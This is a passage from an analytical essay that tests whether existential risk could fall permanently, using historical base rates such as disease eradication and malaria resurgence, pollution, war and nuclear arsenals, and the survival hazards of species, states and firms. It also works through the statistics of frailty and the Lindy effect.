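Researchers should write down a rule for what belongs in the reference class before they start counting, because small changes to the rule can change the result a great deal. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds that events killing at least 1% of the world's population within a decade have occurred at a rate of about 2% a year since 1500. With a 10% threshold, the rate is about 0.2% a year, so someone who chose the threshold after seeing the results could make the estimated risk ten times lower.

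It is also better to report several reference classes than to defend a single one, and to explain why the members of each should behave like existential risk. "Both are quantities" is a weak reason, while "both fall when governments spend money to reduce them" is stronger, and readers can check it.

Reporting several classes also shows how much an extreme prior depends on the choice between them. In an invented example, one class implies a probability of 5% for one version of the hypothesis, another implies 0.1%, and a third implies one in a million. If the classes are weighted equally, the average is about 1.7%, nearly all of it from the most favourable class. For the average to fall below one in a million, that class would need a weight of less than one in 50,000, and few people can be so sure that a comparison is worthless. A defender of a very low prior therefore does better to show that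 even the favourable classes contain no falls as deep and as long as the hypothesis requires.

Memory is a poor source of cases. Someone listing harms that people have reduced will soon remember smallpox, because its eradication is famous, but may never think of a disease that declined for thirty years and then came back. Written records have gaps too. The number of recorded catastrophes rises in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, and even famines follow this pattern, although better technology should have made them rarer. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* therefore suggests that later records may be more complete. The safest source is a list compiled for another purpose, such as a national register of causes of death. One can then take every harm on the list that rose, whatever happened to it afterwards.

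## Count what harmful quantities have done after rising

Nobody keeps a full record of harms that have risen and what they did next. The nearest thing to a large sample chosen without existential risk in mind comes from forecasting competitions. Organisers collect time series (records of one quantity at regular intervals), hold back the last few values of each, and ask entrants to predict them from the earlier ones. According to Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, the first contest open to anyone used 1,001 series from demography, industry and economics. The M3 contest of 1998 used 3,003 and its successor, M4, used 100,000.

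### What most series do next

A no-change forecast, which predicts that every future value will equal the latest one, is hard to beat by much. *Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) applied the same methods to the series from all three contests and measured each error as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the true value. On the M4 series, the no-change forecast was off by 14.7% on average, or 13.5% after seasonal adjustment, while the best method tested was off by 11.8%. For M3, the figures were 16.6%, 15.8% and 12.6%.

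Several of the methods that do better expect a trend to continue for a while and then fade. A damped-trend forecast for h periods ahead is

forecast = L + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × b

where L is the current level, b is the latest change per period, and φ is a number from 0 to 1 that controls the damping. If φ is 1, the trend continues for ever in a straight line, and if φ is 0, the forecast is no change. For values in between, the curve flattens out, and the total further change approaches b × φ/(1 − φ). Take a quantity that stands at 100 and is rising by 5 a year. With φ at 0.8, the forecast is 104 for next year and 107.2 for the year after, and in the long run it levels off at 120.

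Gardner and McKenzie, in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested a model of this kind on the 1,001 series and found it more accurate than models with a straight-line trend, particularly for forecasts far ahead. In *Why the damped trend works* (2010), they used a computer to find the values that best fitted each M3 series. The best fit was a damped trend or drift for 84% or 70% of the series, depending on how the starting values were set. It was almost never the plain no-change model. The direction in which a quantity has been moving is therefore informative, but becomes less so over time. Gardner and McKenzie interpret φ as the probability that a trend survives from one period to the next. At φ = 0.8, a trend breaks after five periods on average, and what follows can be a flat stretch or a new trend in either direction.

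In *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) list "dampen trends/growth rates" first among their principles. They also estimated how strongly each value in a series depends on the one before. The estimates cluster near one, so most of these quantities have little tendency to return to an old level after a change.

For existential risk, this suggests that a recent rise is more likely to flatten than to reverse. Taken literally, it also yields a number as extreme as Thorstad's. Castle and colleagues could roughly reproduce the accuracy of no-change forecasts on the yearly M4 series with a simulated quantity that grows by about 2.5% a year, plus or minus random shocks with a standard deviation of about 10%. The standard deviation of the accumulated shocks grows with the square root of time, so after 200 years it is 0.1 × √200, or about 1.4 in natural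 logarithms, which is a factor of four. A ten-thousandfold fall is 9.2 in the same units, or 6.5 standard deviations. Even without the upward growth, the probability of such a fall under a normal distribution is about 4 in 100 billion.

That number deserves very little trust. The M4 entrants forecast yearly series only six years ahead, so the contest did not test forecasts over 200 years. Castle and colleagues also found that extreme changes are more common than under a normal distribution, and a calculation like this depends almost entirely on extreme changes. Most of the series also describe economic activity, which people usually want to increase. Counting harms that people wanted to reduce, starting with smallpox, gives a different result.

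### Diseases

In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox, the disease infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year and killed about two million of them. The last person to catch it naturally, a hospital cook in Somalia, fell ill in October 1977. In 1978 the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham and caused two more cases, and there have been no known cases since. Annual infections fell by at least seven orders of magnitude in about a decade, and the fall has lasted for 48 years. In the random model above, a fall this large and this fast would be more than 50 standard deviations from the average. The model does not describe cases where people set out to destroy something and have the means to do it.

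Smallpox was an unusually good target for eradication. The vaccine gave long-lasting protection, the virus had no animal host, and infected people were easy to recognise. Once nobody had the disease, countries could stop vaccinating without bringing it back. Smallpox could still return, because laboratories in the United States and Russia keep stocks of the virus, and Canadian researchers showed in 2018 that they could rebuild its relative, horsepox, from DNA they ordered by post.

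The history of malaria is much less encouraging. WHO estimates that the disease killed about 610,000 people in 2024, against roughly 860,000 in 2000, a fall of less than a third. Some countries had far deeper falls in the twentieth century, but many of those falls did not last. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012) reviewed these relapses systematically in *Malaria resurgence*. They searched medical databases, screened 927 records and read 393 reports in full. They defined a resurgence as an increase lasting more than a single year or season after control measures had reduced malaria. They found 75 resurgences in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s.

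Sri Lanka had the most dramatic one. It sprayed houses with insecticide and cut malaria from 2.8 million cases in 1946 to 17 in 1963, of which 11 had come from abroad. This was a fall by a factor of about 165,000, deeper than the strong version of the time of perils hypothesis requires. Following WHO's guidance, the country then stopped spraying. Surveillance weakened, and people moved around more for mining and farming. In 1969 there were 538,000 cases. (Sri Lanka later tried again with more success, and WHO certified it as free of malaria in 2016.)

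In India, malaria cases fell from an estimated 100 million a year in the early twentieth century to about 100,000 in 1965, then rose to six million by 1976. The United States had stopped supplying the insecticide DDT, and India could not make or buy enough. Zanzibar reduced the share of people carrying the parasite from 76% to below 5% in ten years. Its president then suspended the programme because he believed that Africans were "malaria-proof", and by 1973 the share on the main island was 54%.

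Cohen and colleagues explain these relapses as a return to equilibrium. Every place has a natural potential for malaria, which depends on its mosquitoes, climate, housing and wealth. Epidemiologists express it as the basic reproduction number, roughly the number of new infections that one case would cause if nobody were immune. Spraying and drugs hold malaria below the level it would otherwise reach, but they usually leave this potential unchanged, so malaria returns to its old level when they stop. Malaria can stay low without constant effort only if the potential falls, for instance because a country gets richer over several decades.

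Two reviewers classified every cause that the literature suggested for each resurgence. Several causes could apply to the same event, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Suggested cause | Resurgences | Share of the 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker control programme | 68 | 91% |
| Greater potential for transmission, such as migration or new irrigation | 44 | 59% |
| Resistance to insecticides or drugs | 24 | 32% |

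Lack of money was the most common reason for a weaker programme, applying to 37 or 39 of the 68 cases (the paper gives both figures). Poor execution, often from complacency, played a part in 32 cases, war or disaster in 17, and a deliberate decision to stop in another 17. Programmes were often weakened because they had succeeded. Donors phased out their help to Thailand after the share of blood tests that found malaria had dropped to 1.7%, and within six years the share had risen to 8%. Swaziland cut its malaria staff from 36 to seven once the disease no longer seemed a public health problem, and epidemics with thousands of cases followed.

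The evidence on causes is thinner than these percentages suggest. Of the 273 causal claims that Cohen and colleagues collected, only 45 came with any detailed analysis. Weak programmes accounted for 27 of those 45, a smaller majority that still supports the main finding. The finding also fits experiments. At Garki in northern Nigeria, researchers brought the share of infected people below 5%, but it quickly returned to about 50% when they stopped. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* describes a recent example from Uganda, where malaria returned after a successful spraying programme ended and was brought back under control once spraying resumed.

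Cohen and colleagues found the 75 resurgences by searching for relapses, and nobody knows how many control programmes there were in total, so the 75 cannot give a base rate for relapse. They do offer a rate for the 50 programmes that other researchers had listed as eliminating malaria completely. Only four of these (in Armenia, Mauritius, South Korea and the former Soviet Union) appear among the 75 resurgences, a relapse rate of 8% over several decades. The rate would be higher with a looser definition of relapse, since Cohen and colleagues left out a Jamaican outbreak that came 44 years after elimination because it did not become a lasting trend.

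Malaria has usually stayed away from countries that eliminated it, but has often returned to those that only suppressed it. Such resurgences still happen. *Investigating the resurgence of malaria in Rwanda* reports that cases fell from 4.8 million in 2016/17 to 620,000 in 2023/24, then rose to 802,428 in 2024. *Understanding malaria resurgence in the Amhara Region, northwestern Ethiopia* reports that health workers and residents blame a recent resurgence there partly on armed conflict and COVID-19.

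If people keep existential risk low by monitoring laboratories or enforcing treaties, it stays low only as long as they continue that work. If there were a 1% chance in each century that they let the work lapse, the chance that they kept it up for all 10,000 centuries of a million-year future would be 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10^44. Anyone who argues that the fall would be permanent therefore needs a reason to expect either that the source of danger will be removed, as it was when smallpox was eradicated, or that the upkeep will be almost perfectly reliable.

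Cohen and colleagues thought vaccination offered a hopeful model of upkeep. Many countries still vaccinate nearly all children against measles and other diseases that parents rarely see. Before the measles vaccine arrived in 1963, doctors in the United States reported about 500,000 cases a year. The total had fallen by four orders of magnitude, to 37, by 2004. It then rose to 667 in 2014, 1,274 in 2019 and more than 2,000 in 2025, mainly among unvaccinated people. Canada eliminated measles in 1998 but lost its elimination status in November 2025. Worldwide, measles killed an estimated 2.6 million people a year before there was a vaccine and about 95,000 in 2024, a fall of a little over one order of magnitude. The upkeep has worked fairly well for sixty years, but not with near-perfect reliability.

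### Pollution

The gases that destroy the ozone layer are often the first example people give of a global danger that governments dealt with. World production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans, reached about a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s. Governments agreed to restrict them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country eventually joined. Production and use of the main ozone-depleting substances have since fallen by about 99%. It helped that a few companies made the gases and could sell substitutes, and that the treaty limited trade with countries outside it.

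The one partial relapse came after 2012, when emissions of CFC-11, which should have been falling steadily, rose by about a quarter. Atmospheric scientists detected the rise in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had dropped again. The relapse was much smaller and shorter than most resurgences of malaria, probably because there was a monitoring network to detect it and a treaty under which to complain.

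Harm has fallen much less than CFC production. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so total chlorine in the lower atmosphere in 2020 was only about a tenth below its 1993 peak. Scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition around 2066. Similarly, a fall in new dangerous activity would not immediately reduce existential risk if the old materials, weapons or knowledge remained.

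Emissions of sulphur dioxide, which comes mainly from burning coal and causes acid rain, have fallen less evenly. World emissions peaked at around 150 million tonnes a year in about 1980 and had roughly halved by the early 2020s. In the United Kingdom they fell by about 98%, from more than six million tonnes in 1970 to about 100,000 in 2023, as power stations fitted equipment to clean their exhaust, gas and then wind replaced coal, and some heavy industry closed. China's emissions rose until about 2006 and have since fallen steeply, while India's have grown. The British fall has lasted half a century, and the country closed its last coal power station in 2024, so returning to the old level would mean rebuilding an entire industry.

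### Does wealth bring pollution down?

Sulphur dioxide was also one of the first pollutants for which economists found an environmental Kuznets curve. This is an inverted U, in which pollution rises as a poor country grows richer, peaks, and then falls as the country becomes richer still. If harms in general behaved like this, a recent rise would usually be followed by a fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of existential risk produces a curve of the same shape.

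Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger started this literature in 1991 with a paper on the likely environmental effects of the North American Free Trade Agreement, and extended it in *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1995). They took measurements of air and river pollution from monitoring stations in many countries and fitted an equation that, leaving out the other variables, has the form

pollution = a + b₁Y + b₂Y² + b₃Y³

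where Y is national income per person. For most pollutants, the fitted curve turned down before income reached $8,000 in 1985 dollars, or about $24,000 at today's prices. They did not claim that growth would clean the air automatically. They thought the most likely link was that citizens of richer countries demand stricter rules.

The economist David Stern, in *The Rise and Fall of the Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2004), argued that much of this evidence rested on weak statistics. Income and pollution both tend to drift over time, and two drifting series can appear closely related even if neither affects the other. Few researchers had tested for this, and many had left out variables that change along with income, such as technology. Results also depended heavily on which countries were in the sample. Stern and Michael Common estimated in 2001 that sulphur emissions peak at an income of about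 $9,000 in a sample of rich countries, but at more than $100,000 in a sample of the whole world. No country in the data had an income close to $100,000, so the world curve only rose over the range of incomes observed.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Samuel Sarkodie and Vladimir Strezov found an inverted U with an average turning point of about $8,900. But averaging many studies does not remove an error that most of them share, and a single average for several pollutants is hard to interpret. The curve seems to hold better for local pollutants, which harm the people who could vote to reduce them, than for carbon dioxide, which harms everyone a little. Existential risk is more like carbon dioxide because it also threatens everyone.

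Some economists, including Mariano Torras and James Boyce in 1998, found an N shape instead, in which pollution rises again at high incomes. Grossman and Krueger's first paper already contained hints of this. One explanation is that countries use up the cheap ways of cleaning their industry while the economy keeps growing. Another is that the second rise is an artefact of the equation. If b₃ is positive, the curve has to turn up eventually, whatever the richest countries are doing, and in many samples only a few countries are rich enough to show whether pollution really does rise again.

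The equation also cannot describe pollution that falls and then stays at a low level for ever, whatever the coefficients. If b₃ is negative, or if the cubic term is left out and b₂ is negative, predicted pollution keeps falling until it is below zero. So even if economists settled whether the inverted U is real, these regressions would show only that some harms fall from a peak, not how low they go or whether they stay there.

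### Homicide and war

Homicide in western Europe has the longest record of any harm considered here. The criminologist Manuel Eisner collected estimates from court and coroners' records going back to the thirteenth century. They suggest that 20 to 40 people per 100,000 died by homicide each year in the late Middle Ages, compared with about one in the middle of the twentieth century. The old figures are rough, because the populations of medieval towns are uncertain and many victims would have survived with modern medicine. But it is hard to attribute a more than tenfold fall to these problems alone. Historians attribute it to stronger states, courts that replaced private revenge, and changing ideas of honour and self-control.

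The decline was interrupted when homicide rates in much of western Europe roughly doubled between the 1960s and the early 1990s, before falling again. They remained far below medieval levels throughout. The records start when homicide was already high and include no earlier rise, so homicide is an example of a harm that fell from a high level rather than one that rose and then fell.

War deaths rose and fell much more sharply. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that nearly all forms of violence have declined, including war. By his figures, war killed almost 300 people per 100,000 a year at the height of the Second World War, almost 30 during the Korean War, and fewer than one in the early twenty-first century. No two great powers have fought each other directly since the 1950s. Pinker attributes the decline to trade, democracy, international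 organisations and a growing revulsion at violence.

The statistician Pasquale Cirillo and the risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb rejected this reading of the data in 2016. They examined the death tolls of wars over the past two thousand years and found that a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. With such a distribution, the average of past wars is likely to be too low, because the largest possible wars have mostly not happened yet. They estimated that the true expected death toll is at least three times the recorded average. They also found that the gaps between very large wars look random, with no sign that they are getting longer. If wars on the scale of the world wars came at random once a century on average, the chance of having none in the 81 years since 1945 would be about 45%.

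Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, asked in 2018 how long the peace since 1945 would have to last before it counted as evidence of a change. He used a list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, in which a new war began about every two years. He simulated histories in which the rate of new wars and the distribution of their sizes never changed. Long calm periods like the present one, following violent ones like 1914 to 1945, appeared regularly in these simulations. He concluded that the present pattern would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years to be statistically distinguishable from chance.

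Clauset did not show that the danger of a great war has stayed the same. Big wars are so rare that even a real decline in the danger would take a century or more to detect. Pinker can also reply that his case never rested on extrapolating the death rate, and that he gives causes for the decline which the simulations leave out. This is a fair reply, but if we need those causes to see that the peace is more than luck, then the evidence for a lasting decline comes from the causes, and the peace cannot also count towards a base rate as an independent example of a harm that fell for good.

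More recent data have made the fall look less secure. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded about 12,000 deaths worldwide in 2005 from conflicts involving a state, and more than 200,000 in 2022, mostly in Ethiopia and Ukraine. It counted 61 such conflicts in 2024, the most since its records begin in 1946. The death rate is still far below that of the 1940s, but the low point of 2005 lasted only a few years.

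Nuclear warheads are closer to existential risk than anything else considered here. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world's stock grew from a handful in 1945 to about 70,000 in 1986, then fell by a factor of less than six, to about 12,200 at the beginning of 2025. It fell because the Cold War ended and treaties let the two sides check each other's reductions. Most of the fall had happened by about 2010. Since then the United States and Russia have mainly been dismantling weapons they had already retired, while China has roughly doubled its arsenal since 2020. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian long-range arsenals expired in February 2026.

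The number of warheads is also only loosely related to the danger. The first thousand add far more to the harm a war could do than the last thousand, and the chance of a war depends more on politics and false alarms than on the number of weapons. Cutting the stock by 80% therefore did not necessarily cut the risk by 80%, and worsening politics could raise the risk even if no new warheads were built.

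### The count

The table below applies three tests. A harm passes the first if it fell at all after a peak, the second if it fell by a factor of 1,000 or more, and the third if it stayed within ten times its lowest level for a century. The second test is lenient because the strong version of the time of perils hypothesis requires a larger fall, and the third is lenient because it allows a harm to rise to almost ten times its low. Harms with a deep fall come first.

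| Harm | Fell at all | Fell by a factor of 1,000 or more | Stayed down for a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox cases, world | Yes | Yes, to zero | Too soon to tell (48 years) |
| Malaria cases, Sri Lanka | Yes | Yes, by about 165,000 | No, relapsed within six years |
| Measles cases, United States | Yes | Yes, by about 13,000 | No, relapsed within ten years |
| Death rate in war, world | Yes | Borderline, from the worst year to the best | No, rose more than tenfold from 2005 to 2022 |
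| Homicide rate, western Europe | Yes | No, by about 20 to 40 | Yes |
| Ozone-depleting gases, world production | Yes | No, by about 100 | Too soon to tell |
| Sulphur dioxide, United Kingdom | Yes | No, by about 60 | Too soon to tell |
| Nuclear warheads, world | Yes | No, by less than 6 | Too soon to tell |

No harm in the table passes all three tests. Smallpox comes closest, and could pass the third in 2078. The deepest falls are all in diseases, where nobody gains from the harm and people can attack a particular germ. The three harms that rose most clearly because of modern technology (ozone-depleting gases, sulphur dioxide and warheads) have fallen less, and warheads, the most bound up with rivalry between states, have fallen least of the three. This is a reason to doubt that existential risk, which Ord attributes almost entirely to human activity, will fall as smallpox did.

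The shares in the table are not base rates, because the eight rows are not a random sample. Every harm passes the first test because people discuss these harms as examples of decline. A fair list would also include harms that have kept rising, such as carbon dioxide emissions, which set another record in 2025. Including smallpox makes deep falls look more common than they are, because it is one of only two infectious diseases that people have ever eradicated, the other being the cattle disease rinderpest. The results also depend on which places the figures cover. With worldwide figures, malaria and measles would fail the second test, as would sulphur dioxide, whose emissions have only halved.

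These cases also don't show that deep and lasting falls never happen. Four of the eight harms have not yet had the century they would need to pass the third test, and CFCs and British sulphur dioxide show little sign of returning to their old levels. But no record, however long, can show that a fall is permanent. The homicide figures cover about seven centuries, while the strong version of the hypothesis requires the hazard to stay at its floor for at least ten thousand centuries.

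## Count how the risk of dying out changes with age

People can count smallpox cases and nuclear warheads each year, but existential risk is a hazard, and nobody can estimate a hazard from a single survivor. Species, states and firms, however, end often enough for researchers to estimate their hazards. They record how many members of a large group reach each age and what share of those end soon afterwards. If permanent falls in hazard were common, many of the oldest members would already have had one, so the group's hazard would fall with age.

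### Species

In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen plotted how many fossil genera and families survived to each age, using a logarithmic scale. For dozens of groups of organisms, the points lay close to a straight line, which is the pattern a constant risk of extinction would produce. Mammals die out faster than clams, but within each group an old genus seemed to be in as much danger as a young one. Van Valen called this the law of constant extinction. His explanation, the Red Queen hypothesis, was that a species keeps adapting but its rivals, predators and parasites do too, so it never gains a lasting advantage. Existential risk could behave the same way if defences improve only as fast as weapons.

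Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, still treat a constant hazard as a good approximation, citing Van Valen and two fossil studies from 1996. Two other studies found departures in opposite directions, but neither found anything close to a ten-thousandfold fall in risk. In 2008, Seth Finnegan, Jonathan Payne and Steve Wang found that young marine genera were more likely to die out than old ones in most periods. The difference was concentrated among the very youngest genera, and uneven fossil sampling may explain part of it. In 2015, Peter Smits found that the risk to a North American mammal species rose somewhat with its age.

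A species' yearly risk of extinction does sometimes change sharply, but the best-documented recent changes are increases. According to *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a species normally has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying out each year. At that rate, about 4% of mammals would have disappeared between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, but about 34% did, probably mainly because of human hunters. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* reports that about 543 of 29,400 vertebrate species have been lost since 1900, compared with about seven expected at the background rate. When a new danger arrives, the risk can apparently become ten to a hundred times higher within a century.

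### States

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, used dates that the political scientist Rein Taagepera had compiled for 41 ancient empires. Their life-spans fitted an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years. A constant hazard produces this kind of distribution, and under a constant hazard an empire that had lasted three centuries would be as likely to collapse in the next year as a new one. But 41 life-spans are too few to exclude a moderate trend. If the hazard had really been 1.7 times as high at age 300 as at age 30, a sample of this size would have revealed the increase only about half the time.

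A larger study, *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), did find a trend. Across hundreds of premodern states, a state's risk of ending rose over its first two centuries and then levelled off. The pattern was similar in Europe, China and the early Americas, according to Washington State University. The study used two databases. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge helped to compile one of them, which has a strict version in which a state ends when it loses its sovereignty for more than 25 years. The other, Seshat, covers 291 polities.

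Sample size may not fully explain the disagreement. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025) also uses a much larger database than Arbesman's, and again finds an exponential distribution, with a typical time-scale of 300 years. Both exponential results concern empires, which have already grown large, while Scheffer and colleagues included many smaller states. Historians also disagree about when a state begins and ends, and moving those dates can change the apparent hazard at young ages.

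None of these studies found that states generally become safer as they age. States also don't seem to have become more durable over history. In *Cliopatria*, a database of political entities from 3400 BCE to 2024 CE, the largest states became far larger after 500 BCE, yet most still lasted only a few centuries.

*Cliophysics* describes a U-shaped hazard in some African countries. A new political order is at first very likely to fail, then goes through a steadier period, and then becomes more vulnerable again as it loses legitimacy. Other countries in the study followed different patterns.

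### Firms

The data on firms are much better. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. A company was "born" when it first reported sales to the database and "died" when it stopped reporting them. Many were still alive in 2009, so the data give only a minimum life-span for each of those. Leaving them out makes firms look too short-lived, with half appearing to die within seven years. Methods that include them give a half-life of 10 to 12 years.

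A firm's risk of disappearing was roughly constant with age in every business sector. Age was counted from a firm's first reported sales as a public company, which leaves out the start-up years, when many businesses fail. Slightly fewer firms than expected disappeared in the first few years of this count, perhaps because they had just raised money by selling shares. Earlier studies disagreed about the effect of age. Studies of American factories and of Argentinian and Irish newspapers found that young organisations fail most often, research on West German businesses found a lower risk just after founding, and other work suggested that old firms become rigid or obsolete.

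Daepp and colleagues found that mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of company deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused only 8%. The risk of each of these two kinds of death stayed roughly constant as companies aged.

A single constant hazard does not explain very old firms well. At the 10% a year that Daepp and colleagues use for illustration, about one firm in 22,000 would last a century. Among 100 million firms, about 4,500 would last that long and practically none would last two centuries, yet quite a few Japanese and European firms have lasted more than two. The builder Kongo Gumi, founded in 578, was independent until 2006. At 10% a year, its chance of lasting that long would have been about one in 10^62. Some firms therefore either become much safer over time or are much safer from the start.

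### Humanity's own record

We cannot draw a curve of this kind for humanity, because it has not died out. But its survival limits how high the hazard has been, since a high hazard would probably have ended the species by now. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a constant hazard of one in 87,000 a year, or about 0.1% a century, the chance of surviving that long is about 10%. At one in 14,000 a year, or about 0.7% a century, it is about one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the natural hazard is probably below the first figure and almost certainly below the second. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a stricter limit of one in 870,000 a year, which comes from counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago.

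The calculation assumes that a long record of survival is evidence about the risk of extinction, but only a species that has survived long enough to date its own fossils can do the calculation. If reaching that point always takes 200,000 years, every species that does the calculation will find that it has survived at least that long, however dangerous its world was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this matters with four models of how a species becomes able to study its past. In one, this ability requires a single chance step that is equally likely in any year. Even if that step would normally take billions of years, the limits on the hazard rise by less than a factor of two, because in a very dangerous world the few species that take the step do so early. For example, if the hazard is one in 1,000 a year and the step takes a million years on average, the successful species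 take only about 1,000 years, so their record of survival is short.

The bias becomes serious only if early success is practically impossible, as in the model where the process takes a fixed time. The researchers find this implausible. At a hazard of one in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years is less than one in 200 million. Someone who accepts that much luck should also accept that a species might develop science early. They add that some Africans were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

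The limits also agree with evidence that this selection effect barely biases. Estimates for mammals reach at most about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, and other species of the human family typically lasted for 620,000 to 970,000 years. But all this evidence concerns natural dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so it puts no upper limit on the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered diseases.

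The record gives the time of perils hypothesis some support, since it shows that a species like ours can have a low risk of extinction for thousands of centuries. But it can't show that the risk is as low as the strong version of the hypothesis requires. A species would have a 96% chance of surviving 2,000 centuries if its risk were one in 50,000 per century, and an 82% chance if it were one in 10,000, so surviving that long is only weak evidence for the lower risk.

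Catastrophes that people survived are more common than extinctions but are a poor substitute for them. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, disasters that kill 10% of people are ten times rarer than those that kill 1%. If this pattern continued up to 100%, humanity would face extinction about once every 5,000 years, and the chance of it having lasted 200,000 years would be about one in 10^17. The pattern therefore can't hold all the way to 100%, and a change in the rate of ordinary catastrophes need not mean an equal change in the chance of extinction.

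That rate shows no clear long-term decline. Two statistical tests found no significant change between the decades from 1500 to 1900. The period since the 1950s has been calmer. The second half of the twentieth century had one major famine and one major war, compared with nine major famines and five major wars in the first half. This five- to ninefold fall covers a much shorter period than the record before it.

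### Why a group can become safer when none of its members does

The survival of a few very old firms can be explained without any firm improving. Suppose that of 1,000 new firms, half are fragile, with a 20% chance of failing each year, and half are robust, with a 2% chance, and that these chances never change. In the first year, 11% of the firms fail. After ten years, about 54 fragile firms and 409 robust ones are left, and about 4% of them fail in the next year. After twenty years, the annual failure rate is down to 2.3%, because most of the fragile firms have already failed.

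The statistician Frank Proschan described a real example in 1963. He had records of how long the air-conditioning systems on 13 Boeing 720 aircraft ran between failures. When he pooled all 213 intervals, a system seemed less likely to fail the longer it had already run. But for each aircraft, the risk of failure looked constant. Some aircraft had more reliable systems than others, and most of the long intervals came from those.

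Demographers call a person's relative susceptibility to death their frailty. *Frailty or resilience?*, a study of health in medieval London, warns that hidden differences in frailty can distort the mortality pattern of a whole population. Such differences could also help explain the ageing states. Even if each state became steadily more vulnerable, the average risk could level off as the weakest states died out.

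The same mathematics applies to one object whose hazard is constant but unknown. The differences are then between the possible values of its hazard, and each further century of survival makes the high values less credible. The gamma distribution, a common way to describe uncertainty about a positive quantity, gives an exact formula. It has a shape a and a rate b, and its mean is a/b. Let k be the unknown hazard, as a continuous rate per century. (For small hazards this is nearly the same as a probability per century.)

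1. Before any survival is taken into account, the probability density of k is p(k) = b^a k^(a−1) e^(−bk) / Γ(a), where Γ(a) is the constant that makes the total probability 1.
2. If the hazard is k, the chance of surviving t centuries is e^(−kt).
3. Averaging this chance over all values of k gives S(t) = ∫ e^(−kt) p(k) dk. The factor e^(−kt) only changes e^(−bk) into e^(−(b+t)k), so the integral has the same form as before with b + t in place of b, and S(t) = (b/(b + t))^a.
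4. The estimated hazard after surviving t centuries is −S′(t)/S(t) = a/(b + t).

With a = 1 and b = 5, the estimate starts at 0.2 per century, halves after five centuries and reaches 0.01 after 95. It falls even though nothing in the world has become safer.

This kind of fall is also slow. For the estimate to fall ten-thousandfold, b + t must become 10,000 times b, which in the example takes almost 50,000 centuries, or five million years. Other values of a and b can make the fall faster. For the estimate to fall that far from 0.2 in three centuries, b has to be about 0.0003 and a about 0.00006. But someone with those values would already give humanity a better than 99.9% chance of surviving the three centuries. Their average hazard would be high only because they had a tiny credence in enormous hazards, which would kill everyone almost at once. They would think that humanity is almost certainly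 safe already, not that it is in a time of perils.

### The Lindy effect

When something's estimated hazard falls like this, the longer it has lasted, the longer its expected future. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) examines this tendency. For example, a book that has been in print for three hundred years will probably outlast one that came out three years ago. In the narrow form of the effect, the median remaining life equals the current age.

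Ord shows that uncertainty about a constant hazard is enough to produce the effect, which many people explain by saying that old things have become more robust. He starts with a uniform distribution, in which every hazard between zero and some maximum is equally likely, and finds that the estimated hazard approaches 1/t after long survival. The gamma formula with a = 1 has the same limit. Ord's result holds even if the object is getting worse, provided that its hazard grows no faster than some power of time, but not if the hazard grows exponentially, as it does for adult humans. The effect also fades if the hazard is certain to exceed some minimum, because the estimate can't fall below that minimum.

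People disagree about how much to trust such estimates. Gott's rule, mentioned in section one, gives the narrow Lindy effect for anything observed at a random moment of its life. Ord reports that Gott tested it on 44 Broadway plays, and that all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within his predicted 95% intervals. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects that intervals this wide prove little. For the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old, the interval ran from about three more years to 4,800. The same rule gives the journal a 5% chance of lasting another 2,337 years, which seems far too high for a human institution. Ord accepts that the estimate can be right on average and still very inaccurate, and that further information about the object should replace it.

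Anyone who applies the effect to humanity also has to choose when to start counting its age. Counting from the origin of *Homo sapiens* gives a median remaining life of at least 200,000 years. Counting from 1945, because nuclear weapons created a new danger, gives a median of 81 years. Only the second choice accounts for that danger, and under it the estimated hazard falls very slowly, since humanity would have to last until the 2100s for it to halve.

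### Hazards that fall as 1/N

One question in an online discussion of the time of perils hypothesis was whether a falling estimate of risk could be enough for a very long future. A critic imagined one person who gives the hypothesis a credence of 10% and another who gives it 10^−20, which sounds wildly overconfident. But when giving the chance of extinction in the 50th century, assuming humanity gets that far, the second person can say one in 1,000, while the first seems committed to something tiny and so sounds overconfident instead. The critic therefore thought that the appeal to overconfidence couldn't settle the matter.

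The defender replied that the first person could also put the risk of dying out at one in 1,000 for the 50th century and have it halve every century after that. The critic answered that this would make the risk about 10^−18 by the 100th century, which still seemed absurdly low. Both agreed that one in 1,000 would be far too high for the 50 millionth century, since surviving N centuries is evidence that the typical risk per century is below about 1/N.

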